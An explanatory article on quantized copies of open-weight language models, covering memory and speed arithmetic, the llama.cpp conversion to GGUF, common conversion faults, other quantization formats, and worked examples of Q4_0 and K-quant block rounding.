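# Quantized and reformatted copies of open language models and the capabilities they retain

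## What a quantized copy is and why people make them

A quantized copy of a language model stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits than the original does. This makes the numbers slightly inaccurate, but it shrinks the file to a half, a quarter or less of its former size, so the model can run on machines with too little memory for the original.

Such copies exist because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The Paris company Mistral did this in October 2026 with Mistral Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the files were posted on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models. Unsloth, a company that converts other developers' models, offers the same model in ten sizes. Its guide to running the model at home, *Mistral Large 4*, lists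 file sizes from 233 to 1,115 gigabytes (GB).

### Weights, tokens and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation to get the next one.

Most of that computation is multiplication by numbers called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the model's predictions are good. Weights are also commonly called parameters, mostly when people count them, so an 8-billion-parameter model, or "8B", has eight billion weights.

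A developer publishes a model as a checkpoint, which contains the weights, some settings that describe how the network fits together, and a tokenizer, the table that turns text into tokens and back. Anyone with the checkpoint and the right software can run the model without an account or further contact with the developer. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work). Running the finished model requires a processor, the software and, above all, enough memory to hold the weights.

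The memory a model needs depends on its precision, meaning the number of bits per weight. Models usually start at 16 bits, which can form 65,536 different patterns, plenty for a number that needs only about three significant digits. Eight bits can form 256 patterns, four bits 16, and two bits only four. Restricting every weight in a model to the same 16 values would ruin it, so quantized formats give each small group of weights its own scale.

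### How much memory a model takes

A model's size in gigabytes is the number of weights in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight, because a byte is eight bits. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes 8 × 16 / 8 = 16 GB. The table shows how much space the weights alone take for three model sizes, and what kind of machine has room for them.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
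|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB: graphics card with 24 GB | 8 GB: laptop with 16 GB | 4 GB: laptop with 8 GB | 2 GB: recent phone |
| 70 billion | 140 GB: two data-center GPUs | 70 GB: one data-center GPU | 35 GB: desktop with 64 GB | 17.5 GB: graphics card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB: several servers | 1,000 GB: one server with eight of the largest GPUs | 500 GB: one server with eight GPUs | 250 GB: top-end desktop with 512 GB |

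Real files are somewhat larger than this because the scales also take up space and quantizers usually keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into thirteen compressed versions. The 16-bit file was 14.96 GiB, or 16.1 GB in the table's decimal units. A popular 4-bit version was 69% smaller, at about 4.9 GB rather than 4 GB.

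The labels on quantized files are best read as names, because the files can average more bits per weight than their labels state, and the gap widens at the low end. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts Mistral Large 4 at about 1.05 trillion parameters. Dividing Unsloth's file sizes by that number gives 4.6 bits per weight for the "4-bit" file, 2.9 for the 378 GB "2-bit" file, and 1.8 for the "1-bit" file.

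Memory has to hold more than the weights. While generating text, the program stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. The operating system also needs memory. For Large 2, an older model with 123 billion parameters, Mistral lists 297 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits and 75 GB at 4 bits, about 20% more than the 246 GB and 61.5 GB the weights alone would take.

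For the trillion-parameter model, these margins affect which machine a buyer needs. Unsloth recommends 630 GB of memory for its 4-bit file, so the 500 GB in the table is too low, and a desktop with 512 GB will not hold the file. Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory in August, and by November the 512 GB model was on sale from $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. It has room for the 3-bit versions. The smallest file, at 233 GB, should fit on a machine with 256 GB, though that leaves only 23 GB for everything else. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* gives $12,299 as the price of a 256 GB model with 4 terabytes of storage, so a buyer who accepts the coarsest version saves about $10,000.

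Companies with servers face the same choice on a larger scale. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists several servers for the model's 16-bit weights, a single server with NVIDIA H200 or B200 chips for 8-bit weights, and a single server with older H100 or A100 chips for 4-bit weights.

Quantization also lets recent models run on ordinary computers. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Qwen, suggests a 4-bit file for devices with 24 GB of memory and a 3-bit file for devices with 18 GB, provided the conversation stays short. Part of the model is a lookup table that can stay on disk, which reduces the memory needed.

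### Why smaller files also run faster

To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every weight it uses from memory, and on most machines the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Halving the file size halves the bytes fetched per token, so the same machine can generate text faster.

Dividing a machine's memory bandwidth by the size of a model gives an upper limit on how many tokens it can generate per second. Khan (2026) notes that an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits requires reading all 16 GB from memory for each new token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates 14.2 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model by adding up its layers. Apple lists the memory bandwidth of its fastest Mac Studio as 1.2 terabytes per second, which limits it to 75 tokens per second with the 16 GB model and about 245 with the 4.9 GB version.

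Actual speeds follow the ceiling only loosely. The online guide *Quantization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the bytes roughly doubles the speed. On a large server without GPUs, Kurt measured 2.83 tokens per second at 16 bits and 5.03 at 8 bits, which is close to that rule. But the popular 4-bit version was barely faster, at 5.12, and one of the 5-bit versions reached 6.85, faster than all four 4-bit versions tested. The 16-bit run moved only about 45 GB of weights per second, a small fraction of what such a server's memory can deliver, so something other than memory bandwidth was probably limiting these runs. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, raises the same problem for robots and other devices that serve one user at a time. Smaller copies are usually faster, but how much faster depends on the hardware and on how well the software handles each format.

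### Models that use only some of their weights

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Most of the largest open models now use a mixture of experts instead. Large parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing layer selects a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token, plus one that is always on. Maier reports that 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights are active for any one token, or 52 billion including the layers that handle input and output. The smaller Mistral Small 4 has the same arrangement, with 6.5 billion of its 119 billion weights active, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*.

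The design reduces the work per token but not the memory needed, because the next token may need a different set of experts and all of them have to stay in memory. For example, a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory can hold the 378 GB file of Mistral Large 4. If the model were dense, the machine would have to read all 378 GB for every token and could produce about three tokens per second at best. Since only about 5% of the weights are active, it reads around 19 GB per token and could produce up to about 60 tokens per second.

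People run quantized models at home largely because these copies need less memory. A desktop computer is fast enough to run the original model but doesn't have enough memory to hold it.

### Why people want their own copy

People wanted to run language models on ordinary computers before today's largest models existed. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running Meta's LLaMA models. The goal in its original description was to "run the model using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Meta's own software had required NVIDIA hardware. With llama.cpp, Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning.

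People usually make quantized copies for privacy and to reduce costs. Apple advertises both benefits for the Mac Studio, saying that data stay on the machine and that there are no per-token fees. But Apple is selling the hardware, and at $22,299 a buyer would have to process a great many tokens before the savings on fees covered the price.

A less advertised reason is that a downloaded copy remains usable after the developer retires the model. Mistral retired Large 2 from its own service in March 2025 and points users to its successor, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model exactly as before.

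### Reformatting, quantizing and further training

People who republish a model may have done any of three things to it, and everyday talk tends to run them together.

Reformatting changes how the file arranges the numbers but leaves their values entirely or very nearly unchanged. Developers tend to publish checkpoints in a layout that suits research software, while llama.cpp reads its own single-file format, GGUF. A 16-bit checkpoint can be converted to a 16-bit GGUF file of about the same size, and the model should behave as it did before. Kurt used a 16-bit GGUF file as the baseline for judging the compressed versions.

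Quantizing rounds a model's numbers. It ordinarily involves no further training, and any changes in the model's behavior are side effects that the person doing the rounding tries to keep small.

Fine-tuning deliberately changes the model's numbers by training it further on new material, for example to make it write in another style, know more about medicine, or refuse fewer requests. The file stays the same size, but the model may behave quite differently.

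A single download can combine fine-tuning, quantization and reformatting. For example, one person may fine-tune a model, and another may round its weights to 4 bits and publish the result as a GGUF file. GGUF is a file format, but many users speak of it as if it were a kind of compression because most GGUF files are also quantized.

The labels on Hugging Face help only in part. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model's page can state how it relates to the model it came from with one of four labels: "finetune", "quantized", "merge" (a blend of several models) or "adapter" (a small trained add-on). If the publisher does not set the relation, the site guesses it. None of the four labels describes a plain change of format.

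Publishers also get the label wrong. In *docs*, a note on a change to one model's page, Snider and Virgil corrected the label on a version of Google's Gemma 4 from "quantized" to "finetune" because it contained the results of further training. They still labeled a 16-bit conversion "quantized", along with the 4-bit and 8-bit ones, although 16 bits is the usual precision of an original model. Anyone who counts quantized models by their labels will therefore include some unrounded models and some retrained ones.

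The original is not always a 16-bit file. Mistral released both Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3 with most of their weights already in 8 bits. For Large 4, Unsloth compares its file sizes with an 8-bit version of 1.1 terabytes, so the 2,000 GB in the table is more a reference point than the size of a file that people download. Developers also publish compressed versions themselves, so quantization is a normal part of how open models reach their users. When Mistral (2025) released its Mistral 3 family, it advertised "a variety of compressed formats" as a benefit to people building on the models.

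Two questions remain. How much of a model's ability does a compressed copy keep at 8 bits, at 4 bits, and below 4? And when one release becomes dozens of files that anyone can download and copy again, how many copies are in circulation, and how independent is each from the original and the others?

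## How a published model becomes a GGUF file

Two programs in llama.cpp turn a published checkpoint into a quantized GGUF file. A conversion script rewrites the checkpoint as a 16-bit GGUF file, and llama-quantize then makes smaller versions of that file. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for people who want to convert Qwen models themselves, demonstrates both steps on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, with one command for each.

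### What goes into the conversion

A checkpoint stores a model's weights as tensors, which are named grids of numbers. Each layer has several. A small configuration file gives the number of layers, their width and the model's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. The tokenizer has its own files.

Chat models also come with a chat template, a short program that writes out a conversation as one text, with special markers where each speaker's turn starts and ends. This is necessary because a language model only continues a text. The template has to reproduce the layout the developer used in training, because the model may do badly with any other.

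### What the script changes

Developers use different names for the same part of a network, so the conversion script gives every tensor a standard name, as llama.cpp's guide to adding new models shows. For example, each layer has a tensor that rescales the numbers going into attention, the step that relates a token to the ones before it. In layer 5, this tensor is called `transformer.h.5.ln_1` in a GPT-2 model and `gpt_neox.layers.5.input_layernorm` in a GPT-NeoX model. The script renames both to `blk.5.attn_norm`, so the rest of llama.cpp needs only one name for that part.

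Some tensors also need reordering. Falcon, an early open model, interleaves three kinds of attention weights in small groups, and the script groups each kind together. The code is in the GGUF specification, which comes from the developers of ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic. Reordering doesn't change any values, but a mistake would put them in the wrong places, which can ruin a model as thoroughly as wrong values would.

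Converting a model to a 16-bit GGUF file can change its values slightly, because there are two common 16-bit number formats. Qwen trained Qwen3 in bfloat16, which has a wide range but few significant digits. The older float16 format has more digits but a much smaller range. Most weights fit into float16 exactly, but those smaller than about 0.000008 lose digits or become zero, and any above 65,504 do not fit. Qwen therefore suggests writing the GGUF file in bfloat16 to keep most of the information, and says that 32-bit numbers are sometimes a better starting point for quantization. A 32-bit file holds every bfloat16 value exactly, but for this model it takes about 32 GB instead of 16.

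### Making the smaller versions

The second command names the input file, the output file and a preset:

`llama-quantize Qwen3-8B-F16.gguf Qwen3-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M`

The program rounds most of the tensors to fewer bits. A preset determines how many bits each tensor gets, and it can give some more than others. Q8_0 stores most weights in about 8 bits, and Q4_K_M, a popular mixture, averages between 4 and 5. One 16-bit file can be the source for any number of smaller ones, so a person who has converted a model once can produce a dozen sizes by repeating the command with different presets.

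In an optional step between these two, another program, llama-imatrix, runs sample text through the 16-bit model and records which weights affect the output most. llama-quantize can use this record, called an importance matrix, to put the rounding error where it does the least harm. It prints a warning if the user chooses a 1-bit or 2-bit preset without supplying a matrix.

None of these steps includes a check of the resulting file's quality. Qwen usually makes versions at 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits. It sometimes finds that a particular mixture "just does not work" and doesn't publish it, but a less careful publisher could upload such a file.

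### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file has four parts, in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | 24 bytes: the letters "GGUF", the version of the format, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Settings, each with a name, a type and a value, including the tokenizer and usually the chat template |
| Tensor list | The name, dimensions, number format and position of each tensor |
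| Tensor data | The weights, which make up nearly the whole file |

The metadata replace the checkpoint's small files. One entry, `general.architecture`, gives the architecture, and others give values such as the number of layers and the longest text the model can handle. The metadata also include the tokenizer's whole vocabulary as a list. Each tensor has its own entry for the number format, so a single file can mix precisions, as the presets require. The specification shipped with ggml 0.9.7 has 32 formats.

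Every tensor starts at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata set another spacing, and zeros fill the gaps. If the tensor list ends at byte 1,000, for example, the data start at byte 1,024. This alignment allows memory mapping, in which the operating system treats a file on disk as if it were already in memory and fetches each piece when the program first uses it. The weights are stored in the form that llama.cpp computes with, so the program can use them without unpacking or copying them. A model that is still in the system's memory from an earlier run can start again almost at once.

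Having everything in one file makes a model easier to share, because users don't need to install research software, match a tokenizer to the weights or run a conversion. llama.cpp has a command that takes the name of a Hugging Face repository, downloads a GGUF file from it and starts the model. The same file also works in the popular desktop tools Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, which all run on llama.cpp's engine (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*). Publishers often split very large models into several numbered files.

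A publisher can also record a GGUF file's origin inside the file, including the parent model, its source, its license and the name of the person who quantized it. These entries are optional, and so is the file naming convention. A GGUF file can therefore circulate with no internal record of its origin beyond the architecture and whatever its last publisher chose to enter.

### Where the conversion fails

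A GGUF file names the model's architecture but does not contain the code for running it. That code is part of llama.cpp, and someone has to write it for each new architecture. llama.cpp's guide divides the work into three steps: adding the new tensor names to the conversion script, registering the architecture in the main program, and writing the sequence of calculations that turns tokens into predictions. The last step may also require operations that llama.cpp cannot yet perform on some hardware. ggml's developers have considered storing the calculations in the file, which would remove much of this work, but the specification still lists the idea as a future extension.

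The first GGUF copies of a model can appear within hours if its architecture is familiar. Otherwise, a programmer must first add support for it. According to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026), a Japanese summary of the December 4, 2026 release, that version alone added support for Qwen4 35B-A3B, Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo and several other models.

If an architecture is unsupported, the failure is obvious because the script stops or the program can't load the file. Errors are more troublesome when the converted file still loads and generates text. The same release fixed a bug of this kind, which had silently corrupted the expert weights in conversions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Local Model Watch recommends that people who use converted copies of GPT-OSS convert the model again with the new script. The fix does not repair existing files, and every publisher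 who ran the same faulty version would have produced the same damaged weights.

Tokenizer errors can be just as hard to notice. The file contains the vocabulary, but llama.cpp uses its own code to split text into tokens. ggml's developers warn that this code may be less accurate than the original tokenizer and advise using the original where the software supports it. For example, if the original splits a number into groups of three digits but llama.cpp splits it into single digits, the model receives a sequence unlike those it trained on, and its arithmetic may get worse even though every weight is correct.

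Chat templates cause trouble because they are programs written in Jinja, and llama.cpp has its own implementation of that language. Until v1.1.1, this implementation lacked several features, such as counting backwards from the end of a list and reading text one character at a time. Templates that relied on them could fail or format the conversation incorrectly. The publisher may also have included an outdated or incorrect template in the file, in which case users have to download a corrected copy or supply a template themselves.

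Gerganov, llama.cpp's creator, thinks such problems are common. In March 2026 Willison quoted Gerganov's explanation of why people struggle to find local models that work well as coding agents. Gerganov wrote that most of the trouble comes from chat templates, the way software builds prompts, and the harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. Different groups develop these components, and what a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way along that chain". Even so, Gerganov reported in June using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small coding tasks, though with a minimal harness and a short custom prompt.

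The number of public files with serious faults is harder to establish. In *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe the quantized files that their company, Workloft, uses as "routinely broken on arrival". They cite a study that found public files often don't work, but their own test gives little support for this. All three ordinary models passed, and the only failure was a model they had broken on purpose.

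That broken model does show why faults can escape notice. Its perplexity was 1.02, better than the working models' 1.18 to 1.31 (lower means better prediction, and 1 is perfect). Alfred and Bob had measured perplexity on the text that each model generated, so a model that was confidently wrong scored very well. The fault showed up on test questions with known answers, where the broken model got none right and the others got 80% to 90%.

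llama.cpp's maintainers have also become warier of files from elsewhere. They changed their documentation to recommend "known-good" files from their own ggml-org account over other people's uploads, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8468*.

These faults make it harder to measure what quantization does to a model. If a tester runs the original in the developer's software and a 4-bit copy in llama.cpp, the difference in scores includes any errors in the tokenizer, the template and the conversion. Comparing the 4-bit copy with a 16-bit GGUF file, as Kurt did, isolates the effect of rounding because both files share most of these errors. But a broken conversion can then score very well, because the file it is compared with has the same faults.

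### The project behind the format

Gerganov said in March 2023 that he had written the first version of llama.cpp in one evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. Support for other models began that month, when he added Cerebras-GPT to the underlying ggml library, as Willison noted at the time.

Before GGUF, the GGML, GGMF and GGJT formats stored a model's settings as a list of unnamed values. Programs had no way to identify which architecture a file contained, adding a setting for a new model made existing files unreadable, and each architecture needed its own conversion script. GGUF, which Curiosity's *GGUF Format* dates to 2023, gave every setting a name, so developers could add new ones without making older files unreadable. Its structure has changed only twice since, once to support larger models and once to support computers that store bytes in the opposite order. Compatibility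 is still incomplete because ggml's developers have dropped several of the number formats that older files used.

In February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which runs the hosting site and maintains Transformers, the software library in which most developers publish the working definition of a new model. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* describes the two teams' plan for "single-click" integration between Transformers and llama.cpp. If the plan succeeds, new architectures should need less manual work. By September, Transformers could also run GGUF files directly.

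That month NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase would give NVIDIA the main site for sharing GGUF files and the company that employs llama.cpp's core team. llama.cpp first became popular because it could run models without the hardware NVIDIA sells. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it. Gerganov wrote that llama.cpp would continue to support all kinds of hardware. These are only promises, but llama.cpp's MIT license gives users some protection because it lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it without the owner.

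Bevenius (2026) announced the release of version 1.0.0 on November 13, 2026, in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. The number matters mainly to people who build other programs on llama.cpp. Daws (2026), in *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules*, reports that the project committed to raising the first digit whenever a change would break such programs. The matching version of ggml had already removed old functions, according to ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*. Three weeks later, v1.1.1 renamed functions in an extension for specialized models, so the commitment apparently does not cover every part of the software.

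### Other formats for quantized models

GGUF is the usual choice for computers with little or no GPU memory, but people with other hardware often use other formats. These formats differ partly in whether they need calibration, which means running sample text through the model during conversion to decide how to round its weights.

| Format | Purpose | Main hardware | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
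| GGUF | Running models in llama.cpp and programs built on it | Ordinary processors, Macs and most GPUs | Optional, but advisable below 4 bits |
| MLX | Running and fine-tuning models in Apple's MLX software | Macs with Apple's own chips | Not for the standard conversion |
| GPTQ | Serving models from GPUs, mostly at 4 or 8 bits | Mainly NVIDIA GPUs | Required |
| AWQ | Serving models from GPUs, mostly at 4 bits | Mainly NVIDIA GPUs | Required |
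| EXL2 and EXL3 | Fitting a model into a graphics card's memory at almost any average number of bits | NVIDIA graphics cards | Required, with sample text built into the converter |

GPTQ and AWQ are methods of choosing the rounded values, and people use their names for the resulting files. The methods can also be used in making GGUF files. AWQ, for example, uses sample text to rescale the weights before rounding, so that rounding does less damage. Qwen describes how to stop after the rescaling and pass the model to llama.cpp's conversion script.

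GPTQ and AWQ files normally keep the developer's tensor names, configuration and tokenizer files, so they avoid many of the translation errors that can affect GGUF. But the software that runs them usually needs a GPU with enough memory for the whole model.

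## How weights are stored in 8, 5 or 4 bits

To give each small group of weights its own scale, llama.cpp cuts each row of a tensor into blocks, usually of 32 weights. Within a block, every weight becomes a small integer. Multiplying that integer by the scale gives back an approximation of the original:

weight ≈ scale × integer

This is the symmetric form, whose values spread out on both sides of zero. The other form shifts all the values by an offset, which the file also stores once per block:

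weight ≈ scale × integer + offset

In the names of llama.cpp's oldest formats, the digit after the Q is the number of bits in each integer. The ending `_0` means there is no offset, and `_1` means there is one. Q4_0, Q5_0 and Q8_0 are therefore symmetric, while Q4_1 and Q5_1 have offsets. The online *GGUF quantization guide* lists these formats as "ungrouped", which is misleading because they also use blocks.

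### Rounding a block by hand

Q4_0 stores each weight as an integer from −8 to 7. It finds a block's scale by dividing the weight farthest from zero by −8, as the code in *ggml quants* shows. In an invented block of eight weights, a quarter of the real size, the weight farthest from zero is −0.40, so the scale is −0.40 / −8 = 0.05.

| Original | Divided by 0.05 | Integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
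| 0.31 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.09 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| −0.27 | −5.4 | −5 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| 0.16 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

The file stores only the integers and the scale. Restored weights are always multiples of 0.05, and most differ from the originals by at most 0.025, or half a step.

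Dividing by −8 makes use of the one extra integer on the negative side. The weight farthest from zero always gets −8, whatever its sign, and comes back almost exactly. A weight of nearly the same size and the opposite sign can have a much larger error. If this block also contained 0.39, that weight would need the integer 8, which is out of range. It would be stored as 7 and come back as 0.35, an error of almost a full step.

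If the last weight were 1.60 instead of 0.16 and the others stayed the same, the scale would become 1.60 / −8 = −0.20, and the steps would be four times as wide.

| Original | Integer | Restored | Error | Error before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −2 | 0.40 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −0.40 | 2 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
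| 0.09 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| −0.27 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 1.60 | −8 | 1.60 | 0 | (was 0.16) |

The outlier keeps its value, but the seven unchanged weights are stored less accurately. Two of them become zero, and the average error of the seven rises from 0.011 to 0.057. In a real block, one such outlier would reduce the accuracy of 31 other weights.

Eight bits allow much finer steps. Q8_0 divides the largest magnitude by 127, so the steps in the original block would be about 0.003 wide. With the outlier they would be 0.013 wide, still only a quarter of the 4-bit step without the outlier.

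### When an offset helps

Suppose all the weights in a block lie between −0.40 and −0.10. Q4_0 would again use steps of 0.05, and its 16 possible values would run from −0.40 to 0.35, but only seven of them would fall within the weights' range. Q4_1 stores the smallest weight, −0.40, as the offset and divides the distance between the smallest and largest weight by 15. This gives steps of 0.02 and puts all 16 values within the weights' range.

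Few blocks are that lopsided. The weights in the first table run from −0.40 to 0.31, so an offset would narrow the steps only from 0.05 to 0.047. The offset adds another 16 bits to every block, whether or not it helps.

### How fast the error shrinks

Rounding to steps of width Δ produces errors spread roughly evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. The variance (average square) of such errors is Δ²/12. For the first table, this formula gives 0.00021, and the actual average squared error is 0.00019.

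Kurt uses this approximation to show what each additional bit is worth. If a block's weights lie between −a and a, and each integer has b bits, the step is about

Δ ≈ 2a / (2^b − 1)

Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of steps, which halves their width and cuts the error variance to about a quarter. Going from 4 bits to 8 makes the steps 17 times narrower and the error variance 289 times smaller.

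If the damage to a model grows in proportion to the error variance, the 4-bit formats should raise perplexity about four times as much as the 5-bit ones. An older edition of llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the llama-quantize program, allows a rough check with a table, now marked as outdated, of perplexity for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the smaller model, Q4_0 raised perplexity by 0.25 over the 16-bit version and Q5_0 raised it by 0.08, a ratio of about three. For the larger model, the increases were 0.132 and 0.031, a ratio of 4.2. The two formats with offsets gave ratios of 4.4 and 6.5, so the four ratios scatter around the expected value.

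The formula has limits, some of which Kurt notes. It does not cover weights outside the available range, like the 0.39 above, and it is less accurate when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It also counts every error equally, although the same error can affect the model's output far more in one weight than in another. The importance matrix is meant to correct for this.

Blocks help because the step in the formula depends on a, the largest magnitude among the weights that share a scale. If a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 had a single scale, one outlier would widen the step for nearly 17 million weights. With a scale for each block, an outlier widens the step only within its own block. Splitting the eight weights in the example into two blocks of four would return the first four to their original small errors and leave only three weights with errors increased by the outlier.

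### What the scales cost

Smaller blocks need more scales, and the scales take up space. Q4_0 and Q8_0 store theirs as 16-bit numbers, one for every 32 weights.

- Q8_0 uses 32 × 8 = 256 bits for the integers and 16 for the scale. That makes 272 bits, or 34 bytes, and 272 / 32 = 8.5 bits per weight.
- Q4_0 uses 32 × 4 = 128 bits for the integers and 16 for the scale. That makes 144 bits, or 18 bytes, and 144 / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight.

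*Module quant_std*, documentation for a Rust package that handles these formats, lists the same byte counts. By the same arithmetic, Q5_0 takes 5.5 bits per weight. The offset adds half a bit per weight, so Q4_1 takes 5 bits and Q5_1 takes 6.

Cutting the blocks to 16 weights would also raise Q4_0 from 4.5 bits per weight to 5, because there would be twice as many scales. Q5_0 uses only half a bit more, 5.5 bits per weight, and has steps half as wide while keeping blocks of 32. The 16-bit scales therefore limit how small the blocks can usefully be.

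### K-quants: compressing the scales too

K-quants get around this by quantizing the scales as well. Q4_K, the 4-bit version, collects eight blocks of 32 into a super-block of 256 weights. Each block has a scale and a minimum, which plays the role of the offset, and the format stores both as 6-bit integers between 0 and 63. Two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block convert those integers into real scales and minimums. The formula for restoring a weight therefore has two levels:

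weight ≈ (D × s) × integer − (M × m)

Here s and m are the block's 6-bit scale and minimum, and D and M are the two numbers that all eight blocks share. The program subtracts the minimum. According to the C-Kernel-Engine project's documentation, adding it instead is a common bug.

A super-block contains the following:

| Contents | Bits |
|---|---|
| 256 integers of 4 bits | 1,024 |
| 8 scales of 6 bits | 48 |
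| 8 minimums of 6 bits | 48 |
| 2 shared numbers of 16 bits | 32 |
| Total | 1,152 |

Dividing 1,152 by 256 gives 4.5 bits per weight. This is the same as Q4_0, which has no offsets, and half a bit less than Q4_1, which has them.

Quantizing the scales saves space but gives them rounding errors of their own. If one block's scale is 40 times as large as its neighbor's, the larger scale is stored as 63, the largest possible value, and the smaller one, which should be about 1.6, is rounded to 1 or 2. An extreme outlier can therefore still add some error outside its own block, though much less than inside it.

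Q5_K has the same layout with 5-bit integers and takes 5.5 bits per weight. Q6_K drops the minimums and uses smaller blocks of 16 weights with 8-bit scales. It takes 6.5625 bits per weight, according to llama.cpp's *k quants*, the file that first defined these layouts. llama.cpp also has 2-bit and 3-bit K-quants.

K-quants also use more carefully chosen scales. The basic Q4_0 routine computes each block's scale from one weight. One of the K-quant routines in *ggml quants* tries 19 slightly different scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error, with large weights counting for more. The scale it keeps may give the largest weight a small error but make the others more accurate. The search adds little time. On Kurt's 96-core server, quantizing Llama 3.1 8B took 27 seconds with Q4_0 and 42 with Q4_K_M.

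### What S, M and L mean

Q4_K is a format for a single tensor. Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M are presets for a whole model that combine Q4_K with more precise formats. S, M and L stand for small, medium and large. llama.cpp has an L preset only at 3 bits, so a file labeled Q4_K_L uses a custom mixture.

The rules are in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*. In an ordinary dense model, Q4_K_M raises three kinds of tensors to Q6_K:

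- the output tensor, which turns the model's final result into a score for every possible next token;
- the value tensor in about half the layers, which produces the information that attention passes from one token to another;
- the "down" tensor in the same layers, which is the last step of the feed-forward network that follows attention.

The first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third layer in between get the extra bits, which makes 16 layers in a 32-layer model. Q4_K_S also uses Q6_K for the output tensor, but it gives extra bits to the value and down tensors only in the first few layers, and only up to Q5_K.

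According to a comment in the code, value tensors are more sensitive to quantization than others. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, giving them extra bits hardly affects the file size, because the value tensor is an eighth the size of the query tensor, another part of attention. The choice of every third layer looks like a compromise between size and quality, and the code contains no theoretical justification for it.

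With these rules it is possible to predict the size of a file. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion weights, and Q4_K_M divides them as follows:

| Part of the model | Weights | Format | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tensor | 0.53 billion | Q6_K | 6.5625 |
| Value and down tensors in 16 layers | 1.01 billion | Q6_K | 6.5625 |
| Nearly everything else | 6.50 billion | Q4_K | 4.5 |

Kurt's Q4_K_M file was 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit one, which gives a weighted average of 4.89 bits per weight (30.59% of 16). A newer edition of llama.cpp's *quantize* lists 4.8944 for the same model.

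Q4_K alone takes 4.5 bits per weight, but Kurt's text and the *GGUF quantization guide* give about that figure for Q4_K_M. Kurt's estimate of 4.2 bits for Q4_K_S is also too low, because the least precise format in that mixture already takes 4.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model the error amounts to 0.4 GB, enough to matter on a machine where the model only just fits.

The same calculation for Kurt's other files shows how far each preset departs from its main format:

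| Preset | Bits per weight of its main format | Reduction in file size | Bits per weight of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 46.87% | 8.50 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 58.98% | 6.56 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 62.27% | 6.04 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 64.35% | 5.70 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.5 | 65.19% | 5.57 |
| Q5_0 | 5.5 | 65.19% | 5.57 |
| Q4_1 | 5.0 | 68.11% | 5.10 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.5 | 69.41% | 4.89 |
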